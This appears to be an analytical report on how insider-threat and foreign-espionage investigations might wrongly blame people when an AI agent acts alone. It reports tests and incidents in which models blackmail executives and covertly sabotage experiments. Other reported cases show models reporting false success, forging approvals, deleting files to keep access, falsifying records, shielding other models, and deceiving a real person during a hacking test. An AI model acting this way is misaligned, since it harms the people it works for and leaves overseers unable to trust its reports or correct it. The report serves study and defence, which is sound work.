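Some commentators see the incident mainly as the result of a badly designed test. The task was hard, the internet was open, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI had also given some agents the wrong instructions, which in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs ruled out the intended way into the network. Bruce Schneier, who read the prompt that AISI published, argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models found loopholes in the rules rather than breaking them, much as a genie grants a wish too literally. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that models with internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets.

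AISI accepts much of this. It believes the agent was trying to solve the challenge, admits that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, and sees no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But it does not think the faulty instructions fully explain what happened, because agents with the correct ones also took unsanctioned actions in some runs. AISI had never before seen an AI deceive a real person so seriously without being prompted. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that the agent had moved from autonomous hacking to "interactive deception". In April, Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* had already reported that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, sometimes tried to hide its misconduct.

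The two readings are compatible. The agent probably did lie to finish the task, as the loophole argument holds, but it still lied to a particular person, invented a witness and rewrote the evidence after he challenged it. The replays weaken the claim that clearer rules would have been enough, since the model occasionally ignored even a direct prohibition, although the researchers put that prohibition in a summary and not in the original instructions.

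The artificial conditions matter more for estimating how often this happens. After separate test incidents of its own, Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. This suggests that serious cases are rare, although the reviewer was itself a Claude model.

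### Blackmail and sabotage in simulated companies

Experiments with fictional companies more closely resemble the case of an AI insider. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for what it called *agentic misalignment*, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful act that nobody asked for. Each model played an agent called Alex, which read a company's email and could send messages without approval. In one scenario, Alex learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail seemed to be Alex's only way to protect its position and its assigned goal.

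Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some models did it much less often, such as Qwen3-235B at 9%. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model misbehaved. In another scenario, a competitor asked the AI agent for a military contractor's confidential blueprints, and some models leaked them. Someone investigating such a leak at a real contractor would normally suspect a bribed employee or a spy.

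These results show that models could harm an employer, but the models did little to disguise themselves. In Anthropic's demonstration, Claude signed the blackmail message as Alex, its assigned name in the scenario. The scenarios also left the models almost no honest way to reach their goals. But in a variant where Claude first had to judge whether the situation was real, it misbehaved more when it decided the situation was real.

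Newer models do better on the original blackmail test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was 0%. The rate rose to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test, so the improvement depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested.

Lynch and colleagues then searched for new failures in more realistic settings. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The model objected to an experiment, and the project lead overruled it. In one run, the model secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so that training finished normally without doing what the team intended, and then reported a routine success. It disclosed the change only when the project lead asked specific questions about the run.

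Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and openly interfered in 8 others. Of the eleven other models the researchers tested, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in 1 of 20 runs. The comparison does not rank the models fairly, because the researchers developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. In a variant of the scenario, it invented the measurements the team expected, sent a reviewer to a different saved copy of the trained model and edited the accompanying records. Such changes could lead an investigator to suspect the researcher who signed off on the results.

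Models also altered records to protect someone else. In another of the simulations, a company founder had paid himself $35,000 and asked an agent to tidy up the accounts before closing the business. DeepSeek V4 changed or created records that could hide evidence against him in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 1. The models were mostly obeying a dishonest user, but a person under investigation could use an agent in the same way to damage the evidence.

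An AI that reviews another AI's conduct may also shield it. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which Claude had refused an order on ethical grounds and asked whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was no. When told that answering no would help train future models not to refuse, Mythos Preview answered incorrectly in 85.6% of 90 trials. When told instead that answering yes would have that effect, it was wrong in 16.7%. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the original error rate to 6.7%, mainly because the model often declined to answer. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 11.1% of trials under the original conditions, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to care about. Investigators who use an AI to read run records, as METR did at OpenAI, face a similar risk if the model has a preference about the consequences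 of its findings.

### How close the evidence comes to framing

In February 2026, outside any test, an AI agent attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting software Matplotlib. He had rejected the agent's code because the project did not accept submissions from AI agents. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), the agent allegedly responded with a blog post accusing him of "ego and insecurity", then apologised the next day. Lynch and colleagues interpret the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The agent criticised Shambaugh for something he had done, rather than blaming him for its own actions.

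An AI can also leave a person exposed to blame without falsifying anything. In one simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas at a fictional version of Anthropic and came to believe the company was publishing a misleading safety result. Its managers told it to drop the matter. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas then gave evidence to Jenny, a junior researcher, told her how a human could get the information out, and helped her write a question, which she posted herself in a channel that other companies could read.

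A leak investigation would begin with Jenny, whose name was on the post, and might never reach Atlas. But she had acted knowingly, and Atlas had warned her about the risk to her job. Atlas had steered her towards a disclosure it could not make itself, but it had not shifted the blame for something it had done onto her. How often models steer people in this way is unknown, because the researchers had no reliable way to score it automatically.

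In these experiments, the closest an AI came to framing someone was forging an approval. Gemini 3.1 Pro was working as a cybersecurity agent when a colleague called Priya, who was boarding a flight, gave it broad instructions to make the company harder to breach. It put unauthorised security procedures into operation and recorded Priya as their approver. It then tried to create a record of authorisation after the fact, and deleted files when it learned that it could lose its access for making unauthorised changes. An investigator who trusted the record would hold Priya responsible for a decision she had not made. Lynch and colleagues describe this as a single case and do not estimate how often it happens.

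Even there, the apparent purpose was to make the changes look authorised. No AI in these incidents or experiments planted evidence to get someone else blamed. If agents deceive mainly to finish a task or keep their access, they have an obvious reason to appear harmless or authorised, but they would have a reason to incriminate someone only when that helped them finish the task or keep their access.

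## How an insider-threat investigation would respond

An AI agent often works under an employee's name, so an inquiry into what it did may begin as an inquiry into the employee. Security staff have a standard procedure for such inquiries, which in the United States comes mainly from three bodies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes an *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* for organisations of any kind. CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, produces the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*. The National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF) helps federal agencies with classified networks set up the insider-threat programmes that a 2011 presidential order requires, and its *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how to meet the 26 minimum standards for them.

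The federal standards apply to government agencies, and the CISA and CERT guides are voluntary, so an AI company may do things differently. Its security staff would probably still follow roughly the same steps. They would notice a warning sign, decide how serious it is, form a small confidential team, review the employee's account, interview the employee, suspend them and, if a crime seems likely, call the police.

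### Warning signs and triage

Insider-threat staff call a warning sign an *indicator*. Some indicators are technical, such as a large download at an odd hour, while others concern the person's life and conduct, such as debt, a grievance or a resignation. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2026), an effective programme rates the risk that individual insiders pose and works directly with those who seem to be moving towards harm. CISA's latest revision adds advice on employees who leave on bad terms.

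CERT's researchers have long found that employees who steal intellectual property often do it in the weeks around their departure. In the example case, a terabyte of data left the company at 02:10 under the token of an engineer who had just resigned, so it is sensible to suspect the engineer first.

If the model copied the data, investigators can learn little from the time of day it happened. Monitoring software also compares an employee's activity with their past activity, and an agent's work at night distorts that comparison. If an agent has shared an engineer's token for months, its habits are part of the engineer's normal record, and a transfer that would be strange for the engineer may raise no alarm. A new agent's ordinary work can look like a sudden change in the engineer's behaviour.

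If the model was responsible, the engineer's resignation could be a coincidence, but it might also have given the model a reason to act. Martin and Mercer saw no obvious AI equivalent of the employee who turns against an employer just before leaving, and they thought an AI was unlikely to become hostile solely because someone was about to decommission it. Anthropic's blackmail experiments give some reason to doubt this, since many models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them. If the company was going to shut down the engineer's agents after the engineer left, the resignation would have put the model in a similar position. Investigators who treat the resignation only as the engineer's motive would not think to check whether the company planned to shut the agents down.

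Triage means deciding what kind of incident this is and how urgently to act. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), divides insider incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, where "compromised" means that somebody else is using the employee's credentials. A misaligned agent fits none of these well. The engineer meant no harm, and may have followed company policy in letting the agent use the token. "Compromised" comes closest, but investigators who chose it would look for an outsider who had stolen the token, when the company itself had given the agent permission to use it. Haber separately warns that AI agents can exceed their intended scope without any human intending it.

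### The confidential team

In January 2026 CISA advised organisations to assemble a team from several disciplines to manage insider threats. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) describes programmes that combine physical security, cybersecurity, staff awareness and community partnerships. A company's team usually includes security, human resources and legal staff. They keep the inquiry secret to avoid alerting the suspect or damaging the reputation of someone who may be innocent.

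Such a team may not include anyone who understands the company's AI agents. The people who do may well be the engineer's closest colleagues, and the team has good reason to exclude them because they could be friends, witnesses or accomplices. But without them, the team may not know which agents were using the token, where the run records are, or how soon the system will delete those records. At Alibaba, a team that did not know about the training records could not have traced the forbidden traffic to ROME.

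### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Investigators have a strong reason to work in secret, because the culprit may be one of the people responding to the incident. Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at Ubiquiti, which makes networking equipment. The federal prosecutors in New York who charged him said that in December 2020 he used his administrator access to copy gigabytes of the company's confidential data, hid his internet address behind a commercial privacy service, and interfered with logs.

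Ubiquiti then put Sharp on the team handling the breach. In January 2021, while on that team, he posed as an anonymous outside attacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million at the time. The company refused to pay. He was caught partly by luck, because his home internet connection had briefly failed during the copying and his real IP address had appeared in the records.

When the FBI searched his home in March 2021, Sharp denied everything. Agents showed him a record that his PayPal account had paid for the privacy service, and he said someone else must have used the account. A few days later he posed as a whistleblower inside Ubiquiti and told journalists that an outsider had gained sweeping access and that the company was playing down the breach. Ubiquiti's share price fell by about 20% after the stories appeared. Sharp pleaded guilty in 2023 and was sentenced to six years in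 prison.

Sharp made an insider's theft look like an outsider's, and an investigator who remembers the case will be slow to rule out an employee. The case also supports limiting who can follow an inquiry. An AI agent that can read the response team's messages or documents would have some of Sharp's advantages, and the team might not think of it as a member. Removing the engineer from every discussion would not help if the agent could still read them.

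Sharp's excuse, that someone else had used his PayPal account, is also a problem for honest employees. An engineer who says an AI agent used their token is making a similar claim, and investigators have heard false versions of it before. At an AI company the claim may be true, and the run records may show whether it is.

### Reviewing the account

The team next reconstructs what the account did. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) lists CERT's recommended practices, which include monitoring "employee actions" and correlating information about them. An investigator might compare the token's activity with door records, remote logins and activity on the engineer's laptop. This comparison works well when each account has one user.

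Suppose the laptop was off at 02:10. An investigator considering only people would have two obvious explanations: the engineer had scheduled the transfer in advance, or a thief had the token. An agent running on a company server would fit the evidence equally well. Rex Booth, the security chief at SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when somebody or something uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account.

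Once investigators have a suspect, they usually search earlier months for signs of preparation, such as unusual files the person opened or systems they explored. This can make the engineer look worse, because a coding agent may have opened thousands of files under the engineer's token during ordinary work. If the log records only the token, investigators will count all of that activity against the engineer, and a single mistaken assumption about who was using the token will look like months of independent evidence.

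### The interview

An engineer whose agent acted alone may know nothing about the transfer, but an interviewer assumes that the suspect knows what happened and will either explain it or lie. An honest "I don't know" from the owner of the token therefore sounds evasive. The engineer can still say which tasks the agent had, what permissions it needed and whether it had misbehaved before, although an interviewer seeking a confession may not ask.

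The team could also question the model. But a new session normally has no memory of the earlier run unless someone supplies the record, and its answer may be a plausible guess. Martin and Mercer warn against taking a model's written reasoning as a literal account of how it reached its conclusion, and add that people's sincere explanations of their own behaviour can also be unreliable. They cite an experiment in which a model traded shares on an inside tip and consistently hid the real reason for the trade from its manager, though they doubt that this was deceit in the human sense.

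Investigators can test a model repeatedly in a way they cannot test an employee. Martin and Mercer note that software can run large numbers of tests on a model very quickly, whereas assessing a person's trustworthiness takes much longer. The AISI researchers did something similar when they replayed Mythos 5's attack with different information. A replay can show that the model is inclined to act this way, but not that it did so in the incident under investigation.

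### How the FBI suspected the wrong man

An inquiry can go badly wrong even when investigators have years to work on it. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was arrested in 1994, American investigators realised that Ames could not have been responsible for all the secrets they had lost. They looked for a second spy and came to believe that he also worked at the CIA.

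By the late 1990s, investigators had settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer. He had worked on the investigation of Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying, and somebody had revealed that investigation to the Soviets in 1989. Kelley therefore had access to one of the leaked secrets, but so did Hanssen. According to later press accounts, Kelley passed a lie-detector test. The FBI also sent a man with a foreign accent to his door to warn him that he was about to be arrested and offer him an escape plan. Kelley reported the visit. Investigators took his composure as a sign that he was an exceptionally skilled spy. The CIA suspended him in August 1999.

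The Justice Department's Inspector General examined the failure in *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating the Espionage Activities of Robert Philip Hanssen* (2003). The FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees during the search for the spy. Some managers doubted the case against the CIA officer but did not make the investigators consider alternatives. Meanwhile, Hanssen was searching the FBI's case database for signs that his colleagues suspected him.

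The FBI corrected its error because of new evidence from outside. In 2000 it bought material from a former Russian intelligence officer that included a recording of the spy's voice. Investigators expected the voice to be Kelley's but recognized it as Hanssen's.

Pistillo and colleagues cite Hanssen as an insider who misused authorised access and hid it for decades. Kelley's case is more useful for understanding mistaken attribution. The investigators had a reasonable lead, but they had ruled out the group Hanssen belonged to, and could then read almost anything Kelley did as a sign of guilt. A team that considers only human suspects could do the same to the engineer, taking a clean financial record as a sign of careful planning and a calm interview as a sign of training.

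The comparison with Kelley's case has limits. It is famous because it went so wrong, and one case cannot show how often insider inquiries accuse innocent people. The FBI was also looking for a spy who communicated through secret drops and left few records, whereas an AI company may have a complete record of what its agent did and could discover its mistake in hours if somebody checked.

### Suspension and referral to the police

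Suspending an employee involves sending the person home and disabling their accounts, and different departments may handle the two. Disabling the engineer's token also stops any agent that depends on it. But the agent may have other credentials, or a manager may move its unfinished jobs to a service account so that a project does not stall. In either case, the agent continues to work after the engineer is suspended. Even if that agent stops, the same model may be running under hundreds of other employees' accounts.

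The suspension may also seem to confirm investigators' suspicion of the engineer. If the transfers stop when the company disables the token, investigators may conclude that the engineer was making them, but they would also have stopped if an agent or a foreign service had been using the token. If the transfers continue, investigators may suspect an accomplice or a backdoor that the engineer left behind. At OpenAI, agents regained administrator rights with keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, which is a reason to consider that an agent may have regained access in a similar way. Investigators can learn little from either result about who made the first transfer unless they know exactly which credentials they disabled and which agents were using them.

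A company can go to the police without naming a suspect, as Hugging Face did when it reported its intrusion without knowing who was behind it. If the company names the engineer, its theory becomes a formal allegation, and police may search the engineer's home and seize their devices, as the FBI did with Sharp. The evidence that could clear the engineer is probably on the company's own servers, and routine deletion may remove it while detectives examine a laptop.

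Investigators also have a legal reason to focus on a person. Martin and Mercer point out that a human can face legal penalties, while it is unclear whether an AI can be held meaningfully accountable or who should answer for it. If the culprit were a model, police would have to ask whether its developer, its operator or the person who wrote its instructions had broken the law, and possibly none of them had.

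### Definitions written for people

Official definitions largely make the same assumption, that an insider is a person. The covering memorandum for the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards*, sent to federal agencies in November 2012, described the aim as deterring, detecting and mitigating "actions by employees" who might threaten national security. In Britain, the definition that the government's personnel-security authority adopted in 2023 covers any person who has, or previously had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This definition leaves out AI agents, even though Martin and Mercer observe that it makes literally everyone an insider.

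Pistillo and colleagues call this a coverage gap because programmes built on such definitions may not naturally extend to AI models. The kinds of harm in these frameworks need little change. Self-exfiltration, for example, could count as theft of government or contractor property, and code deletion by an AI could fall under CISA's category of "virtual sabotage".

The gap matters more as governments give models more access. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI models now run on the US military's classified networks. They add that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users, who can create agents authorised to work with some of the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. They argue that an AI model may pose a greater risk than a person in the same post, because programmes to catch human insiders already exist. Their argument depends on how well those programmes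 work. Martin and Mercer, who favour extending personnel security to AI, concede that many personnel security practices have little empirical support and that practitioners lack reliable ways to predict which people will become insider threats.

CISA revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, its first update since 2020 and seven weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, rather than its wider role in insider incidents. Several security executives told SecureWorld that the risk from AI agents and other machine accounts was more urgent. The revised guide prepares investigators better for a criminal who fakes an executive's voice than for a coding agent that misuses an engineer's token.

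Two main proposals would bring AI into these programmes. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to test each model in the conditions where it will work, monitor it continuously and block misconduct promptly. Agencies would also define in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, and respond to them by containing the model, revoking its permissions and conducting a formal review. Martin and Mercer propose describing human and AI insiders in the same terms, including how far they act deliberately, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, what they can access and how capable they are. In the example case, asking about outside direction would be especially useful because it would remind investigators that a foreign service could be directing either the engineer or the model.

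### Controls that work on any account

One reply is that no new definition is needed, because existing controls also work on AI agents. Revoking a token cuts off whoever or whatever is using it. Separating duties, so that nobody can both request and approve a sensitive action, restrains an agent as well as an employee. Account monitoring can detect a terabyte of data leaving the organisation before anyone knows who sent it. CISA already advises organisations to control and track access to limit harm from deliberate and accidental acts, and Haber recommends the same basic protections for AI agents as for staff, including minimal permissions and access that expires.

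The reply is largely right about limiting the damage. Martin and Mercer themselves suggest restricting access for both people and AI systems and auditing what they do, although they warn that a determined insider can often get around access controls. Separation of duties needs particular care because it relies on two accounts belonging to two different people. The agent in the AISI test invented a second person to approve its code, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded an approval that a colleague had never given.

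The reply is much weaker on attribution. In the example case, the monitoring caught the transfer and identified the token, and revoking the token would stop that route. But the alert still has the engineer's name on it, and the containment and formal review that Pistillo and colleagues propose for a misbehaving model would begin only after somebody suspected the model.

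## How a foreign-espionage investigation would respond

In the example case the data goes to a rented server abroad, so the company may also suspect a foreign intelligence service. Specialists at security firms and government agencies investigate such cases, starting from the intrusion rather than from an employee. They have traced many intrusions to governments, but their method assumes that a human organisation is behind each one.

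### From technical traces to a government

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), which draws on conversations with investigators in companies and governments, divides attribution into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts work out how the intruder got in and what happened next. On the operational layer, they reconstruct the whole attack and ask what kind of attacker could have carried it out. On the strategic layer, they ask who was responsible and why. Findings on one layer can change the questions on another, and an intelligence tip sometimes starts the investigation before anyone has found a technical trace.

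Technical evidence includes the intruder's software, the servers it contacts, and signs of the operators' language and working hours. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the operators' systems were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, which matched business hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are easy to fake. Investigators can learn more from the servers, because attackers often reuse them to save effort and the company that rents them out may have registration records.

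On the operational layer, analysts look at what the attack required. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, exploited four or five *zero-days*, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Its developers also needed rare technical details of the centrifuges and probably real centrifuges to test it on. Very few governments could have managed this, and probably no private group could have.

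The strategic layer relies most on judgement, because stolen files rarely show who wanted them. Analysts consider which governments would benefit and what else was happening at the time. They therefore tend to be less certain about who was responsible than about how the theft was done.

Investigators sometimes link an intrusion to a foreign government through one person. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the online name "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, and found an online photo album with a folder named "office". The researcher used details in the pictures to identify a building in Shanghai that housed a unit of the Chinese army.

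The best evidence often comes from outside the victim's network. Rid and Buchanan call the range of available sources the *aperture*. In 1998 American officials discovered a series of intrusions, later known as Moonlight Maze, at the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Military investigators could not tell who was responsible from the network traces alone, so they added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. This evidence allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI company has no such sources and would need a government's help to get them.

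Rid and Buchanan also want investigators to state how sure they are. US intelligence agencies use a shared scale in which "very likely" means a probability of 80 to 95% and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. They separately use "high", "moderate" and "low confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. In the example case, the company could be almost certain that the engineer's token was used to send out a terabyte of data, but have low confidence in any claim about who wanted it.

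### Why an AI company expects a state

AI companies have long planned for attempts by governments to steal their model weights. RAND's 2024 study defined five levels of security against such theft. The study identified 38 distinct ways to attack and considered attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The third level should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* defines the fifth as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions.

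The leading companies are well short of the fifth level. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly the third, and *After Mythos*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, finds most of them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. Anthropic (2026) quoted RAND's view that the fifth level is "currently not possible" when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Since May 2025, Anthropic's security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Before then, it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

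These assessments are honest, but they can lead to a mistaken argument by elimination. If a company thinks its defences stop everyone except states and sophisticated insiders, it will conclude that one of those two took any weights that go missing. But a model with legitimate access to the same systems starts behind many of the defences and may need less skill than an outsider to get the weights out. The more access a company gives its agents, the weaker a successful theft is as evidence that a state was involved.

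Investigators may also suspect a particular country. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused Chinese AI firms of trying to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities. Such accusations are a fair reason to investigate China, but they can also bias how investigators interpret weak evidence. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that local Shia activists carried out a cyberattack and assume, without evidence, that Iran ordered it. An AI company could likewise assume that China directed the engineer in the example case if the engineer had relatives there.

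Companies also tend to plan separately for theft and for misbehaving models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers loss of control in its chapter on systemic risks and security in a separate chapter. Anthropic's safety roadmap puts theft and sabotage of its models under "Security" and harm that the models cause on their own under "Alignment". Self-exfiltration belongs under both, so the first explanation for an incident may depend on which team receives the alert.

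Both companies have begun to close this gap. In February 2026, Anthropic planned to keep central records of its critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced monitors that read the reasoning of its Astra model whenever it works as an agent, including in training and tests. The monitors can trigger a security response, so the security team may learn that a model is misbehaving before concluding that a spy is responsible.

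### Olympic Destroyer's borrowed fingerprint

In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The part that erased files resembled earlier malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. That resemblance was only a weak clue, but the file also contained a *Rich header*, a hidden block of data in which Microsoft's programming software lists the tools used to build a program. Security Affairs quotes the security company Kaspersky as saying that this header completely matched known Lazarus malware and matched no other file in its collection.

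Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains why the company did not accept the match. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from the 1990s. But the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and it began with instructions that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. The header could not have belonged to that program, so somebody must have copied it from a Lazarus file.

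Kaspersky then found another copy of the malware with a header that appeared genuine. If its timestamp is correct, the attackers built this copy less than two hours after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels. Kaspersky thinks they were in a hurry and forgot to add the false header.

The discovery removed the best evidence against Lazarus but did not show who was responsible. SecurityWeek reported that other clues pointed to a group widely believed to work for the Russian government, and that another security company had found links to China. According to ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018), US intelligence sources were already blaming Russian military spies in late February. CCDCOE's case file on the attack, *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, records that the British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020. An investigator who proves a clue false still has to start again on the remaining suspects,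 and the person who planted the clue may not be among them.

### Turla's use of Iranian tools

Turla, a hacking group widely associated with Russia, took over another country's tools instead of imitating them. In late 2017 and early 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned twice that Turla was using spying programs called Neuron and Nautilus. A 2019 joint advisory by the NCSC and the US National Security Agency (NSA) then concluded that the programs were very likely Iranian, and that the people behind them almost certainly did not know Turla was using them.

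The agencies worked this out by comparing many victims. On some computers, the spying program had been installed from an internet address linked to Iranian hackers, and a server linked to Turla had later connected to the program. Turla needed the right cryptographic keys to send it valid commands. A log that the agencies recovered from one victim showed that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 addresses for an Iranian backdoor. Whoever installed the backdoors would have known where they were, so the searcher was probably someone else.

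Turla had also broken into the Iranian group's servers. It took lists of victims, login details and recordings of what the Iranian hackers typed, and it used the group's control system to send its own software to some targets.

A victim that saw only its own network could easily have blamed Iran. RFE/RL described the Russian hackers as "pretending to be Iranian". The advisory says that Turla used the tools and access to serve its own intelligence needs, but does not call the operation a false flag. Turla may have valued the misleading trail, but it had enough reason to use the Iranian tools even without that benefit. OpenAI's agents likewise had enough reason to use strangers' tokens at Hugging Face.

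### Which evidence still works against an AI inside the company

The two cases suggest that investigators should give little weight to features that anyone can copy from a published file. Control of servers and keys is better evidence, although one group can take over another's servers, as Turla did with Iranian ones. The pattern of connections between Turla's own servers, the Iranian servers and many victims exposed Turla, but no single victim could see that pattern. An AI acting from inside a company has no foreign headquarters, payroll or history of earlier operations, so investigators would need to test each kind of evidence separately.

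Investigators would check whether a known state group had used the server that received the copied weights in earlier attacks. In the example case, such a history would be strong evidence that the state was responsible, since the model has no earlier operations. It would not be proof, because an agent might have found a leaked password to the same server. Finding no such history would be weaker evidence that a state was not involved, because a state could rent a new server for an important target. The hosting company's payment records may help, but an agent may be using a stranger's account, as in the Hugging Face attack.

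Almost every outside intruder first has to get in, for example with a deceptive email or a stolen password. A model that already works on the system can skip this step. If a thorough search finds no sign of entry, a remote attack becomes less likely, although a foreign service could still have recruited the engineer. Access cannot separate the engineer from the agent in this case because they share a token. Rid and Buchanan treat hard-to-get knowledge as a sign of inside help, but knowledge of the company's internal systems cannot separate the two either, because an agent may have read the same internal documents as the staff.

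An intercepted message in which foreign officers discuss the stolen weights would be the best evidence that a state was responsible. If the model acted alone, no such message exists. An intelligence agency's failure to find one supports the AI explanation only if the agency would normally have heard about a theft of this kind, and the company will rarely know whether it would.

Other companies' records are easier to obtain than an intelligence agency's and may be more useful. OpenAI and Hugging Face found their common intruder by comparing a staging account and a server name, without an intelligence agency's help. When an AI is a suspect, widening the investigation mostly means asking the model's operator, cloud providers and other victims for their records.

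CrowdStrike was able to trace the alias "cpyy" to a building because it belonged to a real man who posted photographs. Investigators tracing "Lena Brandt", an engineer invented by the agent in AISI's test, would have reached only a recently created account. States also invent people, so a false identity does not show that an AI was responsible. Motive helps even less, because a rival government would want a leading model's weights whether or not it had taken them.

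**Reaction to exposure.** According to Rid and Buchanan, the operators of the Careto malware dismantled their operation within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. A Chinese group stopped for 41 days after the security company Mandiant exposed it. An AI agent whose run has ended cannot react to such news, but one that is still running with internet access might. A prompt shutdown therefore suggests that the operator was following the news, but it doesn't show whether the operator was a person or an AI.

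### A state campaign that an AI mostly carried out

Even proof that an AI carried out an intrusion would not rule out a foreign state's involvement. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a spying campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

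The group built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to a spy. At its busiest, it made several requests per second, far more than a person could make.

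Humans chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen passwords inside a network, and deciding what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Humans also had to check Claude's claims, because it sometimes invented findings or reported passwords that did not work.

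A victim would have had few of the traditional clues to the attacker's identity. The group relied mainly on freely available security tools, and Rid and Buchanan had noted that widely used code does little to identify an attacker. The victim could have inferred from the attack's speed that software was doing the work, but not whose software it was or who had approved the attack.

An investigator who read only part of the run records after the OpenAI and AISI incidents might also conclude that an authorised test had gone wrong. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and each task looked harmless on its own. The investigator would then blame a misbehaving AI for a state's operation, which is the reverse of the mistake at Hugging Face.

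Anthropic's evidence is much stronger for the AI's role than for China's. It had records of what Claude did, and its report describes them at length. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes that the company attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence", but Anthropic's report does not explain what linked the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold this, and it shared information with the authorities, but outsiders cannot check the link. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail improves attribution because other investigators can test and add to it.

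### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more campaigns and concludes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, which undermines part of the older method. Anthropic selected unusual cases and can see only how people used Claude, but some of the cases illustrate the problem well.

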